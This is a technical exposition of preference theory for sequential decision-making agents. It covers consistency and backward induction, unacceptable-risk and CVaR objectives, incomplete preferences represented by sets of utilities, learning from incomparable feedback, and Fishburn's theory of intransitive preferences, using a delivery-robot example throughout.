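To prove part 1, we build a policy in the same order. At each history one step before the horizon, we choose an action that leads to a best distribution. Such an action exists because the set of actions is finite and the preferences are total and transitive. We then move back one step at a time, choosing in the same way and keeping the later choices fixed. The resulting policy passes the test because its choice at each history is at least as good as every alternative.

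Neither part uses convexity or interpolation. Only part 1 uses totality, to ensure that there is a best action to choose, so the one-step test works for any consistent preorder, total or not.

With two observations, two actions and a horizon of 2, there are 10 histories before the horizon and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies. The construction needs only 10 comparisons, one for each history. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the construction proves that an optimal policy exists but is impractical for finding one in a long task.

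Consistency is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. The goal of reaching at least a 0.5 probability of arriving on time violates consistency, but a policy that maximizes this probability from every history is optimal for the goal in any environment. The step-by-step construction fails for this goal. In the earlier example, suppose the robot first has a 0.3 chance of arriving on time and chooses only if it misses that chance. At that point, a certain late arrival and a 0.4 chance of arriving on time both miss the threshold, so both count as best. From the start, however, only the plan with the 0.4 chance meets it. Under consistency, the agent can choose any of the best actions at each history without making an earlier plan worse.

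### Bellman's equation as a special case

Bellman's optimality equation, on which much of reinforcement learning relies, follows from the one-step test. Suppose a reward function r expresses the preference relation, and let V_π(h) be the expected total reward under π from history h onwards, including the reward at h. Rewards from before h are the same for every continuation, so they cancel when we compare D^π(h) with D^π(h·a). The test becomes:

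V_π(h) ≥ r(h) + Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) V_π(h·(a, o)) for every action a

The left side is an average of the right sides, weighted by the probabilities π(a | h). An average can't exceed its largest term, so the two must be equal:

V_π(h) = maxₐ [ r(h) + Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) V_π(h·(a, o)) ]

This is Bellman's equation. By part 2 of the theorem, any policy that satisfies it at every attainable history is optimal. Conversely, every optimal policy π satisfies it, because taking a at h and then following π is itself a policy, and π is at least as good.

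### Unacceptable risk

Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a relation that is consistent but neither convex nor interpolating. It draws on a scenario from Jensen's 2012 paper *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom*. Let E be a set of trajectories that count as unacceptable, containing some trajectories but not all. Write A(E) for the probability of E under A. The relation ranks distributions by φ:

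- If A(E) = 0, φ(A) is the expected value of a function u.
- If A(E) > 0, φ(A) = βe^{A(E)}, where β is a number below every value of u.

This definition leaves the sign of β open, but β should be negative. If β is positive, more risk gives a higher score, which breaks consistency. For example, let β = 1 and let u be 3 for arriving on time. A certain on-time arrival then scores 3, which beats a certain collision at e, or about 2.72. Now mix each equally with a certain collision. The collision still scores 2.72, but the on-time arrival drops to e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the ranking reverses.

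With β = −1, the score falls as risk rises. Let E contain the collisions, and let u be 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. P has a 5% collision risk and scores −e^0.05, or about −1.05. Q has a 10% risk and scores about −1.11. So P is better than Q, and arriving late with certainty, which scores 0, is better than both.

Like the lexicographic order in the previous section, this relation ranks every safe distribution above every risky one. But here, punctuality does not affect the ranking among distributions with any risk of a collision, even as a tie-breaker. Unlike the lexicographic order, this relation also has an ordinal representation, φ.

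To show that it is consistent, suppose A ≼ B. Then B has no higher a collision risk than A. There are two cases:

- If A or C is risky, A's mixture with C is risky, and its risk is at least as high as that of B's mixture. So B's mixture is at least as good.
- If A and C are both safe, B is safe too. All the scores are expected values of u, and mixing with C preserves their order.

Convexity fails because adding the same risk to two safe distributions removes any preference between them. A certain on-time arrival is better than a certain late one, but if each is given a 1% chance of ending in a collision instead, both score −e^0.01 and are equally good. Interpolation fails in the same way as under the lexicographic order. A gamble between a collision and an on-time arrival scores below −1 if a collision is possible and exactly 1 otherwise, so no such gamble can match the score of 0 for a certain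 late arrival.

No reward function can express this relation, but backward induction still finds an optimal policy. Suppose the robot can wait at a blocked side street until it clears and arrive late but safely. Continuing gives a 0.1 chance of a collision and scores about −1.11, while waiting scores 0, so the robot should wait. If it does, taking the side streets gives an even chance of arriving on time or late and scores 0.5. The main road scores about −1.11. The optimal policy is therefore to take the side streets and wait if they are blocked.

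Working backwards also matters when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose leaving the depot always carries a 1% collision risk. If the robot leaves safely, it can take a fast route and arrive on time or a slow route and arrive late, and both routes are safe. The two plans are equally good from the depot, but the fast route is strictly better once the robot has left safely. Backward induction starts with this later choice and selects the fast route, while an algorithm that only compared plans from the depot might return the slow one. Expected utility avoids this problem because a worse choice at any point the robot might reach makes the whole plan worse. Rodriguez-Soto proves that, for affine utilities of several rewards, a policy that is best from the initial states is also best from every state it can reach.

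### Do optimal policies use only the best actions?

Under expected utility, an optimal policy never takes an action that is worse than another available one, because an average can equal its largest term only if every term with positive weight is equally large. Colaço Carr and colleagues claim that this also holds for every total consistent preorder.

They call an action a optimal at h if D^π(h·a) is at least as good as D^π(h·a′) for every action a′, where π is an optimal policy. The choice of π doesn't matter, because any two optimal policies are equally good after each possible next observation and so, by consistency, after each action. Both the conference version and the preprint state that a policy is optimal if and only if it takes only optimal actions at every attainable history.

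The "if" half is correct. At each history, a mixture of the best distributions is as good as each of them, and backward induction extends this from the horizon to the start. The "only if" half is false. Its proof relies on part 2 of the theorem, which shows only that a policy that passes the one-step test is optimal, not that an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

The "any chance of success" relation gives a counterexample. Suppose the robot makes a single choice between an action that guarantees an on-time arrival, which counts as success, and one that guarantees a collision. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it has a chance of success, so under this relation its distribution is as good as any other. The coin-tossing policy is therefore optimal, even though it takes the strictly worse action half of the time.

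The claim becomes true if the relation also satisfies convexity. Suppose π takes an action with probability p > 0 at h, and this action leads to a distribution A that is worse than the distribution B after a best action. Replacing the rest of D^π(h) with B gives pA + (1−p)B, which is at least as good as D^π(h). By convexity, mixing both A and B with B preserves the strict preference, so pA + (1−p)B is worse than B. (If p = 1, the mixture is A, which is worse than B.) Taking that best action at h is therefore better than following π, so π is not optimal.

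This argument uses convexity only to show that mixing a worse distribution into a better one, B, makes B worse. The unacceptable-risk relation satisfies this condition even though it isn't convex. If B is safe, adding any risk makes it worse, and adding a worse safe distribution lowers its expected utility. If B is risky, any worse distribution is riskier, so adding it raises the risk. The "only if" claim therefore holds for some relations that lack convexity, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee it.

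### Agents with limited memory

The theorem allows a policy to use the whole history, but an agent may retain only some of its features. Colaço Carr and colleagues state that a policy based on features can be optimal if and only if, at each point in time, all attainable histories with the same features share an optimal action. This condition is sufficient because the agent can take the shared action. The proof that it is necessary relies on the mistaken half of the previous result.

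For example, suppose the robot has seen which of two gates is open but has forgotten. In one history only the left gate leads to success, and in the other only the right gate does, so the two histories share no optimal action. But under the "any chance of success" relation, choosing a gate at random is optimal in both.

Their other result on limited memory doesn't depend on this mistake. It assumes that the ranking depends only on weighted frequencies of feature–action pairs, as in the earlier result on rewards, and that a total consistent preorder ranks these frequencies. It also assumes that the features are Markov, meaning that if two attainable histories of the same length have the same features, then each action gives the same probabilities for the next observation after both, and each action and observation lead to the same new features. Under these conditions, some policy that uses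 only the features and the time is optimal.

The proof again works backwards. Frequencies from before h are the same for every continuation, so by consistency the agent can choose the action with the best future frequencies. By the Markov assumption, these frequencies are the same for all histories with the same features, so the best action is too. The result covers some goals that no reward can express. For example, the designer may want the robot to spend as little time as possible on pavements and to minimize idling only as a tie-breaker. Colaço Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the Markov assumption is strong.

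### The mean of the worst half

Consistency rules out some common ways of managing risk. One is to maximize the mean of the worst outcomes, called conditional value at risk. With a share of one half, this is the average over the worst half of the probability. Consider three gambles:

- A pays 3 for certain, so its worst half has a mean of 3.
- B pays 2 or 10 with equal probability, so its worst half has a mean of 2.
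- C pays 10 for certain.

A is better than B. Mixing A equally with C gives an even chance of 3 or 10, whose worst half has a mean of 3. Mixing B equally with C gives 2 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.75. Its worst half is equal parts 2 and 10, with a mean of 6. The mixture with B is therefore better than the mixture with A, which violates consistency.

This reversal can leave an agent with no optimal policy. Suppose a fair coin toss either gives the agent 10 or lets it choose between A and B. A policy of choosing A with probability q scores 6 − 3q before the toss, so the agent does best by always choosing B. Once the agent has to choose, a policy with probability q scores 2 + q, so it does best by always choosing A.

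Each of these two points has a best plan, but the plans differ. With a finite horizon, any objective that varies continuously with the probabilities has a best plan from each history, because the set of available distributions is closed and bounded. Rodriguez-Soto proves a similar result for continuous utilities of average rewards. If the preferences are also consistent, a single policy is best from every history.

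A total preorder that is both consistent and closed has an expected-utility representation because, as shown earlier, the two properties together imply convexity, and closedness also implies interpolation. Every total consistent preorder without such a representation must therefore violate closedness, which means its ranking changes abruptly somewhere. The "any chance of success" and unacceptable-risk relations change abruptly when a probability falls to zero, and lexicographic orders do so when the first criterion reaches a tie. So the theorem covers goals with absolute priorities or sharp boundaries, in addition to those that reward can express. It doesn't extend to more moderate attitudes to risk, such as caring about the worst half of outcomes, because they violate consistency. The Allais choices, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles, are excluded for the same reason.

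This seriously limits a designer who wants an alternative to expected utility. It also makes the additional goals hard to learn from data. Under the unacceptable-risk relation, an agent has to distinguish a collision risk of zero from a risk of one in a billion, and it could not do that with any realistic number of trial runs.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) approximate the distribution of total reward with N equally likely values. They prove that the resulting error in conditional value at risk is at most proportional to H²/N, where H is the horizon. In a test with 70 steps and N = 1,000, the error grew with the horizon as predicted.

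### Ordinal dynamic programming

Working backwards from the horizon is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many stages by solving the later stages first. In *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, Mitten (1974) proposed replacing the usual numerical objective with preference relations, and gave sufficient conditions for the method to find an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten suggested that a computer present the alternatives at each stage and a decision maker choose the best ones. This was expected to be useful for public projects with several aims that no simple measure of cost or benefit captures. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* followed in 1975.

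Mitten assumes separate preferences at each state, between policies for part of the task. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead derive the comparisons at every history from a single relation on Dist(Ω). They consider this more reasonable because people usually give feedback on trajectories or segments of them. They also drop the Markov assumption about the environment. In their view, the earlier work left it unclear whether its conditions already implied a reward function. Their examples show that consistency does not imply one, because the unacceptable-risk relation and lexicographic orders are consistent but have no reward function.

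Marthe and colleagues reach what looks like a much narrower conclusion. They study objectives that depend only on the distribution of total reward, X, and prove that dynamic programming can optimize only generalized means exactly. These are the expected value of X and the exponential utilities:

(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]

A positive λ favours risk and a negative λ avoids it. Methods that track the whole distribution of future reward don't extend the list.

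The two results differ because they assume different kinds of memory. Marthe and colleagues' recursion computes each action from the current state and future rewards, so it works only if past rewards don't affect which continuation is best. Exponential utility meets this condition because exp(λ(c + x)) = exp(λc) exp(λx). A past reward of c therefore multiplies the exponential term for every continuation by the same positive number, as the reward multipliers described earlier do. Most other utility functions need a record of past rewards.

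In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent has two objectives, and the utility of total rewards x and y is x² + y². The agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). If only future rewards count, (0, 6) is better, by 36 to 32. If the first reward counts as well, (4, 4) is better, by 41 to 37. Rodriguez-Soto evaluates each state by its future rewards and concludes that no policy is optimal at every state. Under Colaço Carr and colleagues' definition, the distribution from a history includes what has already happened, so (4, 4) is the best choice both at the start and after the first reward.

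An agent doesn't always need the full history to do this. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a variable called a stock to the state that can track past rewards. With the worst-half mean, the stock can help the agent carry out the best plan from the start, but it doesn't remove the conflict between that plan and the agent's later preferences.

### Utilities that share only the best policies

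A designer might object that a reward function only has to lead to the right policy, not reproduce the whole ranking. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function quasi-representative at a state if it has exactly the same best policies there as the preference relation. For example, suppose an agent can earn (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the first objective has absolute priority. No linear utility ranks all randomized policies in lexicographic order. But 10x + y is quasi-representative because it is highest at (1, 1), which is also lexicographically best.

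Rodriguez-Soto states that a quasi-representative utility exists for any total, transitive relation with a best policy at every state considered. The theorem covers two kinds of utility, one applied to average rewards and one whose expected value the agent maximizes. The proof assigns a positive number to the best option at each state and zero to all others. This works for a utility of average rewards because the function can take any value at each point.

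Consistency is not enough for expected utility, because the utilities of two outcomes also determine the expected utility of every mixture of them. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with different rewards, and the designer thinks a 50–50 mixture is better than every other mixture. No utility function can represent this preference, because if the two rewards have different utilities, the agent should always take the action with the higher one, and if they have the same utility, every mixture is equally good.

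This part of the theorem still fails when consistency is added. If one action guarantees success and the other guarantees failure, the "any chance of success" relation makes every policy optimal except the one that always fails. Under expected utility, either one deterministic policy is the only optimal policy or all policies are optimal, so no utility function can exclude only the policy that always fails.

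Matching a single deterministic optimal policy is much easier, because the simple reward described earlier for following a desired policy is enough. But the designer has to find the policy before writing this reward, and may need a different reward when the environment changes. The preference relation stays the same, and the theorem guarantees that some policy is optimal under it in every environment with the same observations, actions and horizon.

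## The view that some options need not be ranked: preferences without totality

Totality requires a designer to compare every pair of distributions. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) notes that theorists have long doubted this requirement but usually treat continuity as harmless. If we drop totality but keep the other conditions, a set of utility functions replaces the single one, and some options remain unranked because different functions put them in opposite orders.

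### The small-improvement test

If a designer says that neither of two distributions, A and B, is better than the other, the two may be equally good or incomparable. A small improvement to one of them can distinguish these cases. Let A⁺ be slightly better than A. If A and B are equally good, then by transitivity A⁺ is also better than B. So if A⁺ is not better than B, A and B are incomparable.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's designer accepts two utility functions. Both give 1 to arriving on time and 0 to a collision, but one gives 0.80 to arriving late and the other gives 0.95. The designer considers one distribution at least as good as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under both functions. Let P⁺ be policy P with one percentage point of probability moved from late arrival to on-time arrival.

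| Distribution | Expected utility if late = 0.80 | Expected utility if late = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.860 | 0.9275 |
| P⁺ | 0.862 | 0.9280 |
| Q | 0.900 | 0.9000 |

Q scores higher than P under the first function and lower under the second, so the designer does not rank them. P⁺ scores higher than P under both functions, but the designer still does not rank it against Q. Incomparability is therefore not transitive, because P and P⁺ are both incomparable with Q but comparable with each other.

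A larger improvement makes P better than Q. If 20 percentage points move from late to on-time arrival, P scores 0.90 under the first function and 0.9375 under the second. The test can therefore miss incomparability if the improvement is too large. It can also mislead if the designer's indifference is not transitive. A designer who treats collision risks within one percentage point as equal may see no difference between A⁺ and B, even though the two are comparable.

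### A set of utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives is better. They suggested that a theory without totality would use a many-dimensional utility, but did not work it out. In 1962, Robert Aumann looked for a single function u that gives B a higher expected value than A whenever A ≺ B, and the same expected value whenever A ~ B. For the robot, a function with u(late) = 0.875 meets both conditions. But it also gives Q a higher expected value than P, and a reader can't tell from the function that the designer left that pair unranked.

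Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem by using a whole set of functions. For a finite Ω, their result is:

A preference relation ≼ on Dist(Ω) is a convex preorder that satisfies closedness if and only if some nonempty set 𝒰 of functions on Ω represents it, meaning that A ≼ B exactly when every function in 𝒰 has an expected value at least as high under B as under A.

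If 𝒰 contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility. Manolo (2002), apparently an anonymized draft of the same paper, assumes only consistency but uses a stronger form of closedness, in which the distributions on both sides of the comparison may vary. Convexity then follows from the earlier repeated-mixing argument.

The proof for finite Ω starts in the same way as the proof of Hausner's theorem.

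1. The acceptable directions, which never make a distribution worse, form a convex cone. Without totality, there may be directions for which neither the direction nor its opposite is acceptable.
2. Closedness implies that the cone contains its own edges. Although closedness only concerns mixtures of two distributions, this is enough in finitely many dimensions, because a straight segment from inside a convex set can reach any point on its edge.
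3. Suppose A ≼ B is false. The direction from A to B is then outside the cone, so a flat surface through the origin separates them. This gives a function u on trajectories whose expected value never falls along an acceptable direction but is lower under B than under A.
4. Let 𝒰 contain every function whose expected value never falls along an acceptable direction. If A ≼ B, all of them agree. If not, step 3 provides one that disagrees.

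Conversely, any relation defined by a set of utilities is reflexive, transitive, convex and closed, because each utility's ranking has these properties and intersecting the rankings preserves them. The relation may not be total, because two utilities can rank the same pair of options in opposite orders.

In the triangle of distributions, the robot's two utilities give two families of parallel lines, with slopes of 4 and 19. The riskier of two policies is at least as good as the safer one if it adds at least 19 percentage points of on-time arrival for each extra point of collision risk. If it adds at most 4, the safer policy is at least as good. Between these rates, the designer does not rank the policies. Moving from P to Q adds 8 points of on-time arrival for each point of risk, so P and Q are unranked.

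The set 𝒰 is not unique. Adding a utility with u(late) = 0.90 leaves the relation unchanged because this utility is a weighted average of the other two, so whenever both of them rank one option at least as high as another, it does too. In general, we can add any positively weighted sum of functions in the set, any constant, and any limit of such functions. Manolo proves that these are the only additions that never change the relation, so two sets represent the same relation exactly when making all these additions to each gives the same set.

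When there are three endings, three functions are always enough to represent the preferences, because the directions lie in a plane. With four or more endings, the cone can be round, and then no finite set of functions is enough.

### Undominated policies

If the robot can only choose between P and Q, or randomize between them, no policy is optimal, because none is at least as good as all the others. The usual replacement for an optimal policy is an undominated one, meaning that no other policy is strictly better than it.

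Suppose 𝒰 contains the functions u₁ to uₙ. To find an undominated policy, we can give each function a positive weight wᵢ and maximize the expected value of:

w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

If another policy were strictly better, it would score at least as high on every uᵢ and higher on at least one. Its weighted sum would then be higher, which is impossible. Since the weighted sum is an ordinary utility function, the theorem from the previous section implies that some deterministic policy maximizes it from every attainable history, and is therefore undominated from each of them.

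For the robot, equal weights give u(late) = 0.875 and select Q. The weighted sum selects P if the first function's weight is below 11/27 (about 0.407).

The weights have to be positive. Suppose all the weight is on the second function, which assigns late arrival 0.95. A certain late arrival then ties with a gamble that has a 0.95 probability of on-time arrival and a 0.05 probability of collision. But the gamble is strictly better, because the first function assigns it 0.95 and late arrival only 0.80.

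Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, credits Aumann with a converse, that every undominated member of a flat-sided set of distributions maximizes some function that respects the strict preferences. The set of distributions achievable in a finite-horizon task with finitely many actions is flat-sided because every policy's distribution is a mixture of those from finitely many deterministic policies.

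This converse requires randomized policies. Suppose a third policy, R, gives probabilities of 0.715, 0.20 and 0.085 to on-time arrival, late arrival and collision. Its expected utilities are 0.875 and 0.905, so neither P nor Q is better than R. But a coin toss between P and Q has expected utilities of 0.88 and about 0.914, which are both higher than R's. Maximizing a positively weighted sum of the two utilities therefore never selects R, even though R is undominated if the robot cannot randomize.

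A second problem is that choosing an undominated continuation at each history can produce a dominated plan. Suppose the robot is equally likely to face heavy or light traffic, and each case has a slow route and a fast one. In heavy traffic, the fast route adds 5 percentage points of on-time arrival and 1 of collision risk. In light traffic, it adds 15 points of on-time arrival and 1 of risk. Both gains per point of risk are between 4 and 19, so neither route dominates the other in either case. If the robot takes the fast route only in heavy traffic, it gains 2.5 points of on-time arrival overall for 0.5 points of risk. Taking it only in light traffic is strictly better, because it gains 7.5 points for the same risk. Using the same weights at every history prevents this mistake.

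In reinforcement learning with several objectives, researchers often compute a set of policies instead of a single one. The usual approach, as Rodriguez-Soto describes it, is to find the policies that are best for some possible utility function and let the user choose one once the utility function is known. This assumes that a utility function can express every preference and that every utility function has a policy that maximizes it, but earlier examples showed that both assumptions can fail.

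### How continuity can force totality

A relation defined by two different utilities usually violates interpolation. For the robot, some gamble between a collision and an on-time arrival would have to be exactly as good as arriving late. If the gamble gives on-time arrival probability p, its expected utility is p under both functions, so p would have to be both 0.80 and 0.95. Instead of one break-even point there is an interval:

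- If p is at most 0.80, the late arrival is better.
- If p is strictly between 0.80 and 0.95, the designer does not rank them.
- If p is at least 0.95, the gamble is better.

This relation satisfies closedness, so the earlier result that closedness implies interpolation depends on totality. The relation also violates the Archimedean axiom. At p = 0.95, the gamble is strictly better than arriving late, but mixing in any additional chance of a collision lowers its score under the second function below 0.95, so the designer no longer ranks it above the late arrival.

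This conflict between two forms of continuity is general. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved a theorem about preorders on any connected space, whether or not its points are lotteries. In the restatement by Giarlotta and Watson (2020), a preorder with at least one strict preference must be total if it satisfies two conditions:

- For every option, the options at least as good as it form a closed set, and so do the options it is at least as good as.
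- For every option, the options strictly better than it form an open set, and so do the options strictly worse.

Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proved a version for lotteries. If a convex preorder on Dist(Ω) has at least one strict preference and satisfies any two of closedness, the stronger Archimedean condition and totality, it also satisfies the third. The stronger Archimedean condition requires a strict preference to survive mixing in a little of any other distribution. Dubra's 2010 working paper derives the result from Schmeidler's theorem, but the cone of acceptable directions gives a more direct proof that closedness and the stronger Archimedean condition imply totality.

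Let D be a direction of strict improvement, and let E be any direction that is not acceptable. Turn gradually from D towards E. By closedness, there is a last acceptable direction, F = (1−t)D + tE, with t strictly between 0 and 1. F can't be a strict improvement, because the Archimedean condition would allow us to turn slightly further. Moving along F must therefore lead to an equally good distribution, so −F is also acceptable. Rearranging gives:

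−tE = (1−t)D + (−F)

Both directions on the right are acceptable, so −E is too. Therefore, for every direction, that direction or its opposite is acceptable, which makes the relation total. For the robot, the proof fails at F. The last acceptable direction can have a slope of 19. At that slope the second function is tied but the first still rises, so F is a strict improvement.

McCarthy and Mikkola show that even the ordinary Archimedean axiom, combined with convexity and closedness, leaves little room for incomparability. If two options are unranked, no third option can be ranked above both or below both. They point out that people who find two options hard to compare can usually imagine something better than both. For instance, a guaranteed on-time arrival is better than both P and Q. The designer could satisfy all three conditions and still leave options unranked by ranking distributions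 only when they have the same collision risk, and preferring the one with the higher probability of arriving on time. But then a guaranteed on-time arrival would not be ranked above a guaranteed collision.

McCarthy and Mikkola call this an impossibility result. Since each continuity condition seems plausible on its own, one could use the theorem as a new argument for totality, or even against convexity. The argument for totality seems weak, because the robot's designer violates the Archimedean axiom only when one utility function is exactly tied, and giving up the axiom at such points is a smaller loss than inventing a ranking of P and Q.

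Another approach is to keep the Archimedean condition and give up closedness. In Evren's representation, B is strictly better than A exactly when every utility in the set is strictly higher under B, and the two are equally good exactly when every utility is equal. Maximizing any one of these utilities then gives an undominated option, so zero weights are no longer a problem. The disadvantage, which Evren acknowledges, is that the designer can't call B better if any utility is tied. The gamble with p = 0.95 would be unranked against a late arrival, even though one utility is higher for the gamble and the other is equal.

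### Reasons to leave options unranked

One reason to leave some options unranked is that a designer's values can conflict. A designer may reject the lexicographic view that no number of late deliveries is as bad as one collision, but still have no exact number in mind. Expected utility requires an exact number, but a range from 4 to 19 late deliveries per collision describes what the designer actually thinks.

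Preferences may also belong to a group. If one designer gives late arrival a utility of 0.80 and another gives it 0.95, the relation above consists of the rankings they agree on. Each designer has total preferences, and some options go unranked only when the two have to decide together. Manolo gives coalitions in bargaining as an example and points out that Pareto dominance, the most common ranking in welfare economics, is not total. Under Pareto dominance, one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

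Missing information is a weaker reason for leaving options unranked. Suppose the designer does not know whether customers value a late parcel at 0.80 or 0.95. A supporter of expected utility would assign probabilities to the two values and take the average. Equal probabilities give 0.875, which makes Q better than P. A defender of unranked options can reply that the ranking is sensitive to the probabilities, because a 60% probability for 0.95 raises the average to 0.89 and makes P better. If the designer has no basis for choosing between 50% and 60%, the averages don't determine which option is better.

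The main objection is that the robot must take one of the routes anyway, and an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that the chosen route is at least as good. Manolo replies that incomplete preferences are natural if one instead derives choices from preferences. Choosing P then doesn't mean judging it at least as good as Q. The difference can show up in behaviour, since the same designer might choose P over Q one day and Q over the slightly better P⁺ the next.

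Many models divide choices in which some options are unranked into two stages, as Evren describes. The agent first rules out dominated options, then applies a second criterion, such as staying with the current option. In *A theory of vague expected utility* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004), the second stage consists of heuristics, which can explain cyclic choices. The traffic example shows the danger of settling each case separately, and money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences rely on a similar pattern.

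The objection is therefore partly right. In a known environment where the robot can randomize, any undominated policy is optimal for some utility function, so the robot's behaviour alone may not reveal any incomparability. But the original preferences still matter to the designer, because they show which utility functions would be acceptable and which decisions could be left to someone else. A single utility function doesn't contain this information.

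### Learning from unranked pairs

Most methods that learn from human comparisons fit one reward function, which ranks every pair. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) interprets feedback as strict partial orders over trajectory fragments, so some pairs of fragments can remain unranked in the data. But the method still fits a single reward, and like Aumann's single utility, a reward consistent with all the stated comparisons also ranks the pairs that people left open.

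Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead let an expert say that two trajectories are incomparable, as well as that one is better or that they are equally good. The learner then fits several utilities, one for each objective, such as speed and safety. Existing methods usually discard pairs that the expert cannot rank, although those pairs show where the objectives conflict.

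The model extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option rises with its advantage in utility. With two objectives, let x and y be the first trajectory's advantages on each. The four answers have probabilities proportional to:

- First better: exp((x + y)/2)
- Second better: exp(−(x + y)/2)
- Equally good: exp(α)
- Incomparable: exp(γ|x − y|/√2 + β)

α and β describe how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ describes sensitivity to conflict. Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the first trajectory is ahead by 4 on both objectives, the expert calls it better with probability 0.94. If it is ahead by 4 on one and behind by 4 on the other, the expert answers "incomparable" with probability 0.78. If the two tie on both objectives, the most likely answer is "equally good", with probability 0.48.

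This makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that gives the right answer in extreme cases like these can have a convex loss function. With a convex loss, training can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Convexity fails because advantages of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) should both make "incomparable" likely, while (0, 0), halfway between them, should make "equally good" more likely. If training stops at a local minimum, the bound on the error includes a term that is proportional to how often the expert answers "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. With two objectives, solving a finite number of convex problems avoids this.

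The answers also don't fully determine the utilities. They do identify the sum of the objectives, so a policy that maximizes the sum of the learned utilities also maximizes the true sum. With two objectives, they determine the individual utilities up to swapping their labels and an unknown scale for the conflict between them. If the learner assumes too high a value of γ, the learned objectives conflict less than the true ones. Policies that maximize weighted sums of the learned utilities then still maximize weighted sums of the true ones, but they may not cover all the true trade-offs. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers. Drago and colleagues suspect any method limited to these four answers will have a similar problem.

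They also assume that the number of objectives is known and that experts answer "incomparable" only when objectives conflict. But an expert may also give that answer because the question is ambiguous or information is missing. The model would then include a conflict between objectives that doesn't exist, even though a clearer question might have produced a ranking.

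## The view that preferences may run in cycles: preferences without transitivity

All the views so far keep transitivity. Without it, preferences can run in a cycle, in which a designer prefers trajectory X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. An ordinal representation would need φ(X) > φ(Y) > φ(Z) > φ(X), which makes φ(X) greater than itself. An expected-utility representation is also impossible, because it would supply such a φ. Lexicographic vectors and sets of utilities can't represent the cycle either, because they produce transitive rankings. A cycle also leaves no best trajectory among the three, so an agent that must pick one of them without randomizing has no optimal policy.

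### How majority voting produces cycles

Suppose three people rate three of the delivery robot's trajectories. X follows the main road, Y the side streets and Z a path through the park.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

Each rater's ranking is transitive, but the majority preference is a cycle. The first and third raters prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X, so each majority is two to one.

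This matters for learning from feedback because developers usually pool comparisons from many people. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the pooled preferences can be intransitive even if each person's preferences are transitive. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites McGarvey's 1953 result that any pattern of pairwise winners can arise from majority voting by some group of voters.

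One person can produce the same cycle by applying majority rule to criteria. If ranking the three routes by speed, safety and noise gives the same three rankings as the raters gave, a designer who prefers whichever route is better on two of the three criteria prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

### Fishburn's theory

If no number can be attached to each option, a number can still be attached to each pair. Peter Fishburn developed this idea in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982), following earlier work by Germain Kreweras. A function Φ(A, B) is positive when A is strictly better than B, negative when B is strictly better, and zero when they are equally good. By itself this says very little, because some such function exists for any strict preferences. Fishburn's theory adds two requirements:

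- Φ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Φ(B, A) = −Φ(A, B).
- Φ is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each argument. For example, Φ(αA + (1−α)B, C) = αΦ(A, C) + (1−α)Φ(B, C).

The values for pairs of trajectories then determine all the others:

Φ(A, B) = Σ A(ω)B(ω′)Φ(ω, ω′), summed over all pairs of trajectories ω and ω′

This is the average of Φ when one trajectory is drawn from A and another, independently, from B. For the three raters, let Φ be the number who prefer the first trajectory minus the number who prefer the second. Then Φ(X, Y) = Φ(Y, Z) = Φ(Z, X) = 1.

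Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, proves that such a Φ exists exactly when the preferences satisfy three conditions:

1. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
2. **Convexity, in Fishburn's sense.** If A is better than B and at least as good as C, it is better than every mixture that gives weight to both. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better", and if A is exactly as good as B and C, it is exactly as good as their mixtures.
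3. **Symmetry.** Suppose A is better than B, both are better than C, and B is exactly as good as an even mixture of A and C. If some mixture of A and C is as good as an even mixture of A and B, this remains true when A and C trade places throughout.

The second condition compares a fixed A with mixtures, whereas the earlier convexity condition mixes the same C into both sides of a comparison. Continuity and Fishburn's convexity ensure that, if some distribution is better than B and another is worse, a linear function shows which distributions are better than B. The scale of each such function is arbitrary, but symmetry allows the scales to be matched so that Φ(A, B) = −Φ(B, A). Φ is then unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

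Fishburn counts two options as equally good whenever neither is better, so totality holds by definition. The theory therefore cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability.

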